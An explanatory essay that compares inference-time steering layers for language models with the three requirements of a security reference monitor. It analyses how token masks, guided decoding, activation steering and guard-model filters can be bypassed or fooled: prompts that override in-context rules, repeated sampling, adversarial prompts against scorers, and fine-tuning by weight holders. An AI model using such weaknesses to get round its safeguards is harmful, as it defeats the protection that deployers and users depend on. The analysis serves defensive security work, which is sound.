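# Can inference-time steering layers meet the requirements of a security reference monitor?

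## The three requirements of a reference monitor

A reference monitor is the component of a computer system that checks every access a program attempts, such as reading a file or writing to a disk, against what the program's user is authorized to do. The idea became influential through a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which set three requirements for a reference monitor. It must be protected from tampering by anyone it checks, run on every access, and be small enough for someone to show that it is correct.

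Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, raise a related problem. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but training doesn't produce a rule that anyone can inspect. Companies that run models therefore add steering layers. A steering layer is any mechanism outside a model's weights (the numbers set by training) that changes or blocks the model's output while it runs. Some layers rule out particular words, some adjust the computation inside the model, and others read the answer and can block it. Whether such a layer deserves the trust that engineers place in a reference monitor depends on how well it meets the same three requirements, so we need to know what they meant in 1972.

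### The user who programs the machine

Early computers served one user at a time, so the Air Force could protect secret data by isolating each run. Time-sharing ended this isolation by putting several people's programs in memory together, with only the operating system to keep them apart. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, named the resulting danger the malicious user: someone with legitimate access who can write programs for the machine and means harm. Unlike an outsider, the malicious user doesn't have to break in first, and has "the use of the computer as a tool to help his penetration". The Air Force coped by clearing every user for the most secret data on the machine, or by buying separate machines.

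The operating systems of the day offered little defence. Hardware confined ordinary programs to their own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that protection suspended because it needed access to all of memory. A flaw anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine, so anyone who wanted to trust the system had to check all of it. Anderson judged it "virtually impossible" to validate even the static design of a system with 100,000 or more instructions. He saw no practical way to validate its behaviour in execution, given all the paths that control might take.

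Could one simply hire people to attack the system and see? The Air Force had "tiger teams" for this, and Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the executive summary of the same work, gives them little weight as evidence. A team that breaks in has found a flaw. A team that fails has shown only that the security of the system is unknown. (None of the known teams had failed.)

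### Anderson's three principles

Anderson proposed shrinking the part of the system that has to be trusted. A reference monitor, as an abstract concept, compares every reference a program makes with a list of what its user may do. The list is like a matrix in which each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object (a file, a device or another program), and each cell holds the operations that the subject may perform on the object, such as read but not write. Anderson called the hardware and software that implement this concept the reference validation mechanism. Later writers often use "reference monitor" for both.

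Anderson wrote that the mechanism "must be tamper proof", "must always be invoked", and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that assure its correctness. He considered the first requirement self-evident because nobody can guarantee the mechanism's integrity or certify the system if anyone can alter the mechanism, by program or by hand.

The second principle covers all programs, including the operating system. Anderson allowed that designers might have to suspend the check for some programs, but those programs then count as part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis.

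The third principle requires the mechanism to be small enough for someone to demonstrate that it is complete, faithful to the model and correctly implemented. Anderson equated this with being "capable of being proved to be correct". Size is a stand-in for provability, but people misread this principle most easily because "small" sounds like a limit on lines of code. A proof also needs something to prove, so even a tiny mechanism would fail without a formal statement of what "secure" means for the system. Anderson therefore wanted designers to begin by writing that statement.

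Anderson applied the three requirements to GCOS III, an operating system running on a Honeywell computer. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, which is a crude kind of reference monitoring. But programs depended on GCOS for input and output, and most of GCOS ran with the register's check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If GCOS itself is counted as the monitor, it has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and fails the requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. On tamper-proofing, Anderson simply cited successful break-ins. The same dilemma applies to language models, where a narrowly defined monitor leaves something unchecked and widening it to cover everything leaves far more to verify.

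He was also pessimistic about adding security to a finished system, as steering layers usually do. His complaint was that piecemeal additions leave no way to tell whether every place that needs a control has one. This is a reason to be suspicious of steering layers, but it doesn't settle the question, because a layer at a true chokepoint might avoid the problem.

### NEAT and the trusted computing base

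Security engineers now often list four requirements, under the acronym NEAT: non-bypassable, evaluable, always invoked and tamper-proof. *Just in Time Assurance* (Alves-Foss and Vanfleet, 2010) defines these terms for systems with many small monitors. Evaluable restates Anderson's third principle, and tamper-proof explicitly covers a monitor's data as well as its functions. The main change is that Anderson's "always invoked" requirement is split in two. A monitor is non-bypassable if no information path leads around it, and always invoked if it enforces its policy for every object it manages. A doorman at a building's only entrance is non-bypassable, but he is not always invoked if he waves through anyone he has checked once before. Complete mediation requires both properties.

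A monitor also depends on things outside itself. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the security policy. This includes the monitor, the processor it runs on, whatever stops other programs from overwriting the monitor, and every program exempt from the monitor's checks. Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues (2008) recount in *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* that designers who followed Anderson's precepts had to exempt many functions. In one system, KSOS, these included the printer software and the programs that dumped and restored data. Each exempt program needed its own assurance, and it was unclear what "secure" should mean for a program that the main policy did not cover. Even when the monitor checked every access to files and memory segments, programs could still leak secrets through the monitor's internal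 records.

Monitors in use today also fall short of the ideal, so it would be unfair to hold a steering layer to it. *TALISMAN* (Capobianco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated search for tampering flaws and applies it to SELinux, AppArmor and Tomoyo, three access-control modules for Linux. A monitor checks whether its policy allows a subject to perform an operation on an object, and the search tested whether untrusted input could corrupt the arguments to that check. Across 145 functions, it verified 80% of the 351 arguments. SELinux did best, with 243 of 282 verified, and Tomoyo did worst, with 13 of 33.

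Of the remaining 70 arguments, eight were false alarms and 39 needed manual analysis. The other 23 traced to a real vulnerability in AppArmor and Tomoyo. Both modules identify a file by its name, but the file system can interpret the same name by different rules, so a rule that denies access to a file may fail to apply. The check ran with its code unaltered, but it evaluated one name while the system opened a file under another. Capobianco and colleagues treat this as a failure of the tamper-proof requirement and add that the requirement of verified correctness had also gone unexamined.

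### How a language model writes

A language model on its own does far less than an operating system. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, describe it as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) to a probability for each possible next token. It keeps no state between calls and has no effects on the world. Everything a chatbot writes comes from a loop that ordinary software runs around that function:

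1. The software assembles the context, a single sequence of tokens that holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents.
2. The model passes this sequence through its layers. Each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode what the model has computed up to that point.
3. The final layer yields a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary.
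4. The software turns the logits into probabilities. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of token *i*, its probability is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) over all tokens *j*.
5. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and starts again, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

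If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting 2 from the first logit would lower that token's probability to about 21% but would not rule the token out.

A steering layer can act at three points in this loop. It can read or change the activations in step 2, before the model has computed any scores. It can change the logits between steps 3 and 4, as in the example, or set a forbidden token's probability to exactly zero. It can also check finished or partly finished text and either deliver or withhold it. In each case the layer is part of the software that runs the model. The weights don't require it, and the model returns its logits to whatever program calls it.

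Operators also write rules into the context itself ("never discuss the following"). Li and colleagues found that such rules satisfy none of Anderson's three criteria. This is because, as step 1 shows, the rule and the user's text reach the model in one sequence, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart, so enforcement depends entirely on the whole model. Controls outside the model can do better, but they don't always fully meet the criteria either. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents a monitor for the actions of AI agents, but acknowledges that it is only partly tamper-proof and meets the third criterion only through a pattern matcher that an adversary can get around.

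### Tamper-proof against whom?

Anderson considered one adversary, the people with accounts on the machine. The Air Force owned the machine and wanted the monitor to work. Anderson said that the concept assumes reliable identification of users, physical protection of the equipment and secure communication lines. With a language model, at least three parties might want the check removed, and they have very different powers.

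Anderson thought a secure query system was feasible on the machines of his time, at some risk, provided its users had no other facilities and could not program. A chatbot's user only sends prompts and receives answers, but a prompt works partly as a program because the model does not separate instructions from data. The user is therefore arguably closer to Anderson's programmer than to someone looking up flight schedules, even with no access to the computer that runs the model.

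The deployer runs the model as a service or builds it into a product, and so configures its safeguards. They can switch a filter off or never install it. The weight holder has a copy of the model's parameters and can run them on any software they choose. Anderson's assumptions exclude the equivalent case for a mainframe, in which the attacker has taken the machine itself.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that how well a control works depends a good deal on the adversary's role. The study rates twenty mechanisms for governing models while they run, against adversaries in four roles (developer, deployer, end user and fine-tuner) and at three levels of capability. Fifteen of the twenty already have commercial technology behind them, but that readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples,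 removes the enforcement controls inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive it. These are one researcher's ratings, and a second rater who scored seven of the mechanisms agreed exactly on five. Still, the broad pattern follows from who controls the inference loop. A steering layer may be tamper-proof against users but offer no protection against a weight holder, such as a fine-tuner with a copy of the weights, so a single yes or no on whether it is tamper-proof would mislead.

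### From files to text

Anderson's vocabulary carries over to a text generator more or less as follows.

| Term | Operating system | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A user, or a program acting for one | The model, writing for whoever sent the prompt |
| Object | A file, device or program | A token, a string, or a piece of knowledge |
| Operation | Read, write, execute | Emit a token, deliver an answer |
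| Policy | A matrix of permitted operations | A token list, a grammar, or a description of harmful content |

The top row is disputed. Li and colleagues treat the model as the system's processor, while another analysis they discuss treats it as the untrusted user. A chat service also often cannot determine whether a question about lethal doses comes from a nurse or a poisoner, whereas an operating system can look up what an authenticated user may see.

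Objects are the hardest part of Anderson's scheme to map onto steering layers. An operating system controls access to things with names, so it can check a request by looking up the name. Tokens have names too, so a layer that forbids particular tokens fits the scheme rather well. But hardly anyone cares about the tokens themselves. Deployers want to withhold content such as working instructions for a weapon, which has no name. It can appear in any language and in endless paraphrases, so a text filter has to recognise it by meaning. This is harder than the problem that caused AppArmor's failure, where one file could be reached by two spellings of its name, because dangerous knowledge has no fixed list of wordings to check.

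Operations pose a different problem. A reference monitor receives the complete request when a program tries to open a file, but when a model emits a token, any harm usually lies in a sequence the model has not finished generating. A steering layer can either decide early, based on a fragment, or withhold the text until there is more to evaluate.

A vague policy makes the third principle harder to meet, because a proof of correctness needs an exact statement of what the mechanism should do. A list of banned strings provides one, unlike a ban on "harmful" outputs. Greater precision would help only up to a point, because *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that some exactly defined policies on outputs cannot be checked without error.

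This problem has come up before in computer security. According to Boettcher and colleagues, the early security kernels (the cores of operating systems built on Anderson's plan) were often used for "guards", programs that passed data from secret systems to less secret ones after removing certain fields or checking for forbidden keywords. The kernel's policy prohibited any flow in that direction, so it did little to show that a guard was safe, and a key part of the safety argument had to rest on the filter. John Rushby, a co-author, had earlier proposed a smaller kernel that would only keep programs apart and control the channels between them, with trusted filters running on top. This kernel was easier to verify, but each filter needed its own safety argument.

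## Hard token constraints and what a run-time check can enforce

The steering layer closest to Anderson's monitor is the token mask, a rule that sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to exactly zero. It resembles the monitor because a program outside the model decides before every token what may come next. Developers mostly use masks for formatting, to prevent mistakes such as a missing quotation mark, which can make an answer useless to a program that has to read it. *Structured outputs*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes such constraints for answers in JSON (a common format for structured data) and for the inputs that a model passes to software tools. The same mechanism could enforce a security policy.

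### One step of a token mask

The simplest masks run on a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states plus a table that gives the next state for each character. For every token of output, the software does the following:

1. It reads the automaton's current state, which summarises the output so far.
2. It works out which tokens the rule allows from that state.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
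4. It draws a token at random from what remains.
5. It runs the characters of that token through the automaton to get the new state.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, ab and ba, plus a stop marker, and the string "ab" must never appear in the output. A run-time check can enforce this rule with two states.

| State | a | b | ab | ba | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is empty or ends in b | allowed | allowed | masked | allowed | allowed |
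| Output ends in a | allowed | masked | masked | masked | allowed |

At the start, the mask removes only the token ab. If the model gives 20% to a, 10% to b, 50% to ab, 10% to ba and 10% to stopping, removing ab leaves half the probability, so rescaling doubles the other figures to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. If the first token drawn is ba, the output ends in a, so any token starting with b would complete the forbidden string. The mask therefore removes b and ba, as well as ab, which contains the string itself. The model can then only write another a or stop.

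Banning only the token ab would not block the string ab, because the model could still write a and then b, a and then ba, or ba twice. With four tokens, someone could list all the bad pairs, but this is impractical for real vocabularies, which have tens of thousands of tokens, and for longer forbidden strings, which can be spread over many tokens. The automaton avoids the problem because it reads characters, regardless of how the model splits them into tokens.

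The mask enforces its rule exactly, but it can change the text more than expected. Once the model writes an a, it can never write another b, so every output is some number of b's followed by some number of a's. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) also notes that masking can distort the model's distribution. In the example, the probability of a rises to 40% at the first step even if the model would nearly always have followed that a with b, because the rescaling ignores how likely the model was to break the rule later.

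### Grammars and their bugs

Checking JSON takes a stack as well as a fixed set of states, because its brackets can nest to any depth and the software has to track which ones are still open. This combination is called a pushdown automaton. It can follow a context-free grammar, the kind of rule set that defines the syntax of JSON and most of the syntax of programming languages. Grammar-constrained decoding masks every token that could not lead to a complete text allowed by the grammar.

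The main difficulty is again the mismatch between characters and tokens. Parsers first group characters into units such as numbers, keywords and brackets, but a model's token may contain half a keyword or two brackets at once. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that earlier methods either took more than a second per token or needed more than 30 minutes to prepare for a grammar. The paper's algorithm, GreatGramma, builds a table listing, for each token and each partly read unit, the sequences of units that could result. During generation, the software only checks which of those sequences the parser would accept, which takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token.

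A correct mask is both sound and complete. It is sound if every token it allows leaves a valid way to finish the text, and complete if it allows every such token. Soundness matters more for security because an unsound mask lets forbidden output through.

Widely used masks have failed in both ways. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran four open-source engines on the official test suite for JSON Schema, a language for specifying what a JSON object must contain. The table shows how many of the suite's 45 feature categories had at least one failure of each kind.

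| Engine | Allowed invalid output | Blocked valid output | Could not process the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1 | 7 | 25 |
| Llamacpp | 7 | 18 | 37 |
| Outlines | 8 | 16 | 42 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 5 | 3 |

An engine cannot enforce a schema badly if it rejects it, so the low numbers in the first column partly reflect the high ones in the last. XGrammar accepted nearly every schema but enforced many of them too loosely. Some looseness is a documented choice. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes an option that lets an object's entries come in any order, but with this option the grammar stops tracking whether all the required entries are present.

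Blocking too much also does harm. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that an incomplete mask, which blocks some valid code, can reduce the functional correctness of the output by up to 97%. The most damaging omission was an optional space before an equals sign, which the models apparently tended to write.

### A machine-checked proof

Since November 2026, one token mask has had the kind of correctness proof that Anderson's third principle requires. In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, to prove that GreatGramma's checker is sound and complete. This means that when the output so far, *w*, is valid, the checker allows a candidate token *v* exactly when some further sequence of tokens *u* makes the text *wvu* belong to the grammar. It allows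 the model to stop exactly when *w* is already a complete text.

Bhat and colleagues found a bug in the published algorithm, which two of the four authors had helped design. Take the pattern "any number of ab's, then one a". After reading "ab", the automaton is back in its start state. To allow empty outputs, the original construction let the model stop whenever the automaton was in that state, so the model could also stop after "ab", which is not a complete match. They fixed this by adding a separate start state that the automaton never re-enters.

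The proof is about 9,400 lines long, including a worked example for a simple form of JSON. It assumes that every character is also a token and that the grammar has a separator, such as a space or a new line, that always ends the preceding unit and otherwise means nothing. Python and YAML may not meet the second assumption because they use indentation to mark structure. The theorem also takes the lexer and parser (the components that group characters into units and check their order) as given, so it does not rule out mistakes in translating a policy into those components. The verified program includes an exponential-time search, so it is probably better seen as a reference version than as something to deploy.

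Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a test suite, which can find errors but can't rule them out. The evidence covers the checker's yes-or-no answers, but not the code that applies them to the model's probabilities. That code is also part of the trusted computing base and needs a separate check.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Even a cleverer check could not enforce every policy if it works by watching a program's steps and halting the program when the next step would break the policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider concluded that monitors of this kind, which include reference monitors and firewalls, can enforce only safety properties.

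An execution is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. A policy *P* is a safety property if every execution *σ* that violates *P* has a finite prefix *σ′* such that every extension of *σ′* also violates *P*.

Three conditions together limit such a monitor to enforcing safety properties. It observes only one execution, so whether an execution satisfies the policy must depend on that execution alone. It has no access to future steps, so it can't allow a violation that later steps might correct, since the program might stop first. And if it rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps.

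Access control is a safety property, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret file. Information flow is not, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced with a different secret, which a single run doesn't show. A rule that a chatbot's answer must not depend on a confidential document in its context has the same problem, so no monitor that sees only the answer can enforce exactly that rule. A halting monitor also can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. Schneider adds that some safety properties can't be enforced by any monitor. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

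A token mask makes the model pick a different token instead of halting it. Schneider considered monitors that substitute an acceptable step for a forbidden one and concluded that the difference did not matter, so masks too can enforce only safety properties. The rule against "ab" is a safety property. "The output is a complete JSON object" is not, because a half-written object breaks the rule but more text could fix it. A mask enforces the nearest safety property, which is that the output can still become a valid object and the model stops only when it has. If the answer reaches its length limit halfway through, the user gets broken JSON even though every token passed the check.

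### Edit automata

A monitor that can hold text back can do more. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated monitors as editors of a program's stream of actions and set two conditions for enforcing a policy properly. All output must obey the policy (soundness), and the monitor must preserve the meaning of any execution that already obeyed it (transparency). *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) defines a property of token masks that is closely related to transparency. It calls a mask minimally invasive if the mask leaves unchanged any valid output that the model would have produced without it.

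*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines two kinds of monitor. Let *Q* be the set of the monitor's states and *A* the set of actions the program can attempt.

- A truncation automaton maps each pair of a state and an attempted action either to a new state, in which case the action goes ahead, or to "halt". This is essentially Schneider's monitor.
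- An edit automaton maps each such pair to a new state together with either an action from *A* or nothing. If it returns an action, the monitor inserts that action into the output and the program's own action keeps waiting. If it returns nothing, the monitor suppresses the waiting action.

The automaton can accept actions and halt programs using only insertion and suppression. It accepts an action by inserting a copy and then suppressing the original, and it halts a program by suppressing every action from then on.

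An edit automaton gets its extra power from being able to suppress a series of doubtful actions while the program carries on as if they had happened, and then insert them all once the series turns out to be valid. This lets it enforce what the 2005 paper calls infinite renewal properties, in which every valid infinite execution has infinitely many valid prefixes and every invalid one has only finitely many. This class includes all safety properties, as well as rules about transactions, where each transaction is invalid until its last step completes it. Enforcement also requires that doing nothing counts as valid and that a program can decide whether any given finite sequence of actions obeys the policy.

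If every execution is finite, as a chatbot's answers are, every property is a renewal property. So a monitor that holds back the whole answer can enforce any policy that meets those two conditions. For example, it could hold back a JSON object until it is complete, and deliver nothing if the model reaches its length limit first.

This advantage depends on being able to wait. The 2003 paper also proved that, when a program can attempt any sequence of actions, monitors that must release each valid action before looking at the next can enforce only safety properties, however much editing they can do. A monitor for a chatbot that displays its answer word by word is in much the same position. Some actions can't wait at all. For example, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then see how the recipient responds. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of waiting to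 AI agents by holding doubtful actions until a separate check releases or refuses them.

### The mask against the three requirements

A mask works well for a rule like the one against "ab". Every token is chosen by a random draw, so a mask applied just before the draw can't be bypassed, provided the software applies it at every step. A developer who rents access to a model can't confirm that the software does this. The software library citeformer makes models cite their sources by number. According to its *Guarantees* documentation, the library masks tokens itself when the model runs locally, but with several hosted models it relies on the provider to reject bad output because it has no access to the provider's sampling.

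The mask is also tamper-proof against someone who only writes prompts, because a masked token's probability stays at zero however high a prompt pushes the model's score for it. This holds only if the user can't influence the grammar. Park and colleagues mention systems that predict a suitable grammar from the prompt, and in those systems the subject would be helping to write the policy. Like other steering layers, the mask gives no protection against the deployer or anyone who holds the model's weights.

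Anyone can verify the "ab" table by checking its ten cells by hand, and the Lean proof shows that exact verification is also possible for grammars.

### Form and meaning

These constraints govern only the form of the output. In an adversarial test described in citeformer's documentation, a prompt told the model to cite sources 7 and 8 when there were only six. The model did so every time without the mask and never with it, because the mask gave those numbers zero probability. But the mask can't ensure that source 3 supports the sentence that cites it. Citeformer tests that with a separate language-inference check after the text is written, and nothing in the library checks whether the source itself is right.

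Geng and colleagues found the same gap in arithmetic. When masks required a number as the answer to school maths problems, accuracy was between 81.6% and 83.8% depending on the engine, slightly above the 80.1% without a mask. The remaining answers were well-formed but wrong. They also describe how a mask might cause an error by blocking the comma when a model is about to write "89,000", so that the model writes "890000" instead.

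Researchers have extended exact rules somewhat beyond grammar. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* aims to generate scripts that finish and run without errors, which requires context-sensitive rules that finite and pushdown automata can't express. *ChopChop* (2025) constrains what generated programs mean as well as how they are written, but its guarantee holds only if the constraint can be checked soundly. Code can realistically meet that condition because a programming language's definition determines what a program does, whereas English has no comparable definition of what a paragraph conveys.

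The rule that an answer must not explain how to make a nerve agent is arguably a safety property, since no later sentence can take the explanation back. Schneider's result therefore doesn't rule out enforcing it. The problem is the condition that a program must be able to decide whether a given text breaks the rule. An automaton treats all outputs that lead to the same state alike from then on. That works for "ab", where only the last character matters, but the meaning of a sentence can depend on anything that came before it, including terms that the text itself has defined. No table of forbidden strings would be complete either, because the explanation can be paraphrased.

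Answers have a maximum length, so the number of possible answers is finite and some automaton for the ban must exist in principle. But to build it, someone would have to judge every possible answer, and the automaton would be far too large for anyone to check, so it would fail Anderson's third requirement.

Schneider described a milder version of this problem in ordinary software. One of his example policies forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has only two states, but it captures the intention only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For a given program, an engineer can hope to list all of these ways.

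A deployer can instead choose a stricter rule about form that implies the ban. A mask that limits the whole answer to one of the letters A to E will stop a model from writing out weapon instructions, and it resembles the restricted query system that Anderson thought feasible, but it also blocks nearly every harmless answer. Most practical schemas are looser and include at least one free-text field. In the maths tests, for example, the answer had to be a number, but the schema also included a field called "reasoning". A mask ensures that such a field opens and closes with a quotation mark, but it barely restricts what the model writes in between.

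## Steering logits and activations during generation

Unlike token masks, which control only the form of a text, guided decoding is meant to influence its meaning. At each step, a second model scores the candidate tokens, for example by how likely each is to lead to a harmful answer, and the software adjusts their logits accordingly. Activation steering acts earlier, by adding a vector to the model's activations before the model computes the logits. Both methods change how likely different outputs are, but neither normally rules any out.

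### How a score changes the odds

Let *p*(*x*) be the model's probability for token *x*, *s*(*x*) the score of that token, and *a* a number that sets the strength of the steering. Guided decoding draws the next token from a new distribution *q*, where

*q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) × exp(*a* × *s*(*x*)).

This is the same as adding *a* × *s*(*x*) to the token's logit. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that the formula comes from finding the best possible trade-off between a high average score and staying close to the original model, where *a* sets how much closeness to give up for a better score. Such a trade-off is sensible for tone or helpfulness, but an access rule isn't supposed to involve one.

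Suppose the model gives the unsafe token a probability of 0.90 and the safe token 0.10. For each token, the scorer estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe, and *a* is 10. If the scorer gives the safe token 0.7 and the unsafe token 0.4, the unsafe logit falls by 3 relative to the safe one. If the scores are 1 and 0, it falls by 10.

| Change to the unsafe token's logit | Its new probability | Chance of at least one unsafe choice in 1,000 tries |
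|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Practically 100% |
| Lowered by 3 | 0.31 | Practically 100% |
| Lowered by 10 | 0.0004 | 34% |
| Masked | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes independent tries, so the chance of sampling the unsafe token at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>1000</sup>, where *q* is the token's new probability. At 10,000 tries, the 34% becomes 98%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses the same reasoning for whole answers, but warns that a model's outputs aren't always independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer tries.

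Lowering the unsafe token's logit by 100 would reduce its probability to about 3 in 10<sup>43</sup>, which is effectively zero. But the penalty only applies to tokens that the learned scorer flags as unsafe, and a penalty that strong also effectively bans any safe token flagged by mistake. Increasing the strength therefore turns more of the scorer's mistakes into bans. The mask against the string "ab" didn't have this problem because its rule was exact.

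A soft steering layer can run at every token, but it only changes the probabilities of possible next tokens. Unlike Anderson's monitor, it makes no allow-or-deny decision, so an unsafe token may appear even when the layer works as designed.

Formatting allows a direct comparison between activation steering and masks, because a correct JSON mask would make every completed answer valid. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of three models towards JSON. The share of valid answers rose from 61% to 74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 63% to 69% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 69% to 81% on Gemma-7B-it.

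### Where the scores come from

Early methods such as PPLM (2020) and GeDi (2021) used small classifiers to guide word choice. DExperts (2021) compared two small models, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. SafeDecoding (2024) compared a safety-trained expert with the original model.

Current versions of this idea are often called contrastive decoding. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) gives the new logit as (1 + *β*) times the expert's logit minus *β* times the anti-expert's logit. With *β* set to 1, if the expert is evenly split between a safe and an unsafe token and the anti-expert gives the unsafe one 90%, the safe token ends up with 90%. SafeInfer, described in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), gets its anti-expert by fine-tuning a model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. It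 also adds a vector, derived from examples of safe answers, to the main model's activations.

Contrastive decoding usually includes a hard cut-off that removes every token whose probability under the expert is less than some fraction of the top choice's probability. Without it, subtracting logits can promote absurd tokens. The cut-off is not a safety mask, because the expert's top choice always survives it, even when that token is harmful.

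Reward-guided methods train a scorer directly. ARGS takes the most likely tokens, adds a weighted score to each one's probability and picks the highest total. Controlled decoding uses the exponential formula above. Scoring each candidate separately is slow (see the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, 2025), so GenARM and its successor *UniARM* (2026) use a reward model that works like a language model and predicts a score for each possible next token.

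Other designs build safety into speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks together. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), the small model has extra safety training and also steers the large one. *SafeSpec* (2026) adds a safety check to the drafting loop and samples several continuations in search of a safe one. It describes this as a move from hard blocking to "probabilistic risk mitigation", a phrase that fits soft steering in general.

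All these scorers have to judge unfinished text. "First, weigh out the powder" could begin a bread recipe or instructions for making something dangerous, so the score has to average over the ways the answer might continue. The same difficulty arises outside safety. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) left token-level methods out of its programming tests because whether code works depends on the whole program.

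### A hard threshold on a learned score

Einbinder and colleagues replace the exponential formula with a cut-off. A small network scores each candidate token by using the model's activations to estimate the chance that the finished answer will be safe. The software draws a batch of candidates and accepts the first whose score is at least a threshold *c*. This restores an allow-or-deny decision, but the decision is based on an estimate.

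If the scorer were perfect and an acceptable token always existed, the chance of a safe ending would never fall below the threshold *c* after any token. Even in theory, then, a threshold of 0.9 could let one answer in ten turn out unsafe. With a real scorer, the only guarantee that still holds is about needless interventions, where the filter changes an answer that would have been safe anyway. If every candidate in the batch fails, the software uses the one with the highest score, whereas a reference monitor would refuse.

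The method still raised the share of answers rated harmless on all three datasets, from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5%, and from 86% to 92.5%. Controlled decoding, at a gentle setting chosen for comparison, reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both supplied the safety labels for training the scorer and graded the final answers, so the tests could miss some harms that the scorer had also learned to miss. Random noise as large as the normal variation in the scores cut the harmless share on one dataset from 93.5% to 85%. An attacker searching for prompts that mislead the scorer could presumably do more damage.

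Here too, a stricter threshold can disturb more safe answers. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with a perfect scorer and a threshold of *c*, the share of safe answers disturbed is at most *c*/(1 − *c*) times the average odds of an unsafe answer. If every prompt has a 90% chance of a safe answer, this limit is 11% for a threshold of 0.5 and 44% for 0.8.

### Claims of guaranteed safety

Some methods come with a theorem about safety itself. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe InferenceGuard, which they say produces safe answers with a probability approaching one. Each answer starts with a safety budget. As the answer grows, the software subtracts the harm scored by a trained cost model and tracks what is left. In the theory, an answer that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

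By the theorem, if the best way of choosing tokens has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget almost surely. This follows directly from the infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, since any positive chance of incurring it would make the expected cost infinite. The difficulty lies in the assumptions that some way of staying within the budget exists, that the software finds the best one, and that the cost model measures harm correctly.

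In practice, InferenceGuard searches a limited number of sampled continuations, so it may not find the best policy. It kept 91.04% of answers within budget with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Both figures use the cost model's definition of harm. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) to future work.

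In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) make a more modest claim that is easier to test. Their algorithm generates text one claim at a time, each roughly a sentence. After each claim, a guard model (a classifier trained to detect unsafe content) checks the text so far, and if the risk is too high, the algorithm redraws the claim. Checking whole claims eases the problem of judging fragments. Kang and colleagues also run the system on calibration prompts to calculate an upper limit on its average risk, which holds with a chosen level of confidence.

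Under their formula, a measured risk of zero on 1,000 calibration prompts would give a limit of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. A limit of one in a million would require about three million prompts, all with a measured risk of zero. Kang and colleagues tested a target of 10%, and every configuration they tried stayed below it. The algorithm took about seven seconds per answer, or less than five with caching. Generating ten answers and picking the safest took over 40 seconds.

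"Risk" here means the probability of harm that the guard model assigns, so a harmful answer counts as low-risk if the guard model misclassifies it as safe. The limit also depends on future prompts resembling the calibration prompts. Ordinary users' prompts may resemble them, but attackers deliberately choose unusual ones.

Kang and colleagues prove separately that redrawing leaves the relative odds of acceptable answers unchanged. The proof assumes that a guard model that flags the beginning of an answer would also flag every possible continuation. Schneider's definition of a safety property similarly requires that nothing later can repair a violation. Guard models may not meet this condition. For example, one might flag a paragraph that quotes a racist claim, then pass the full answer once the next paragraph has refuted it.

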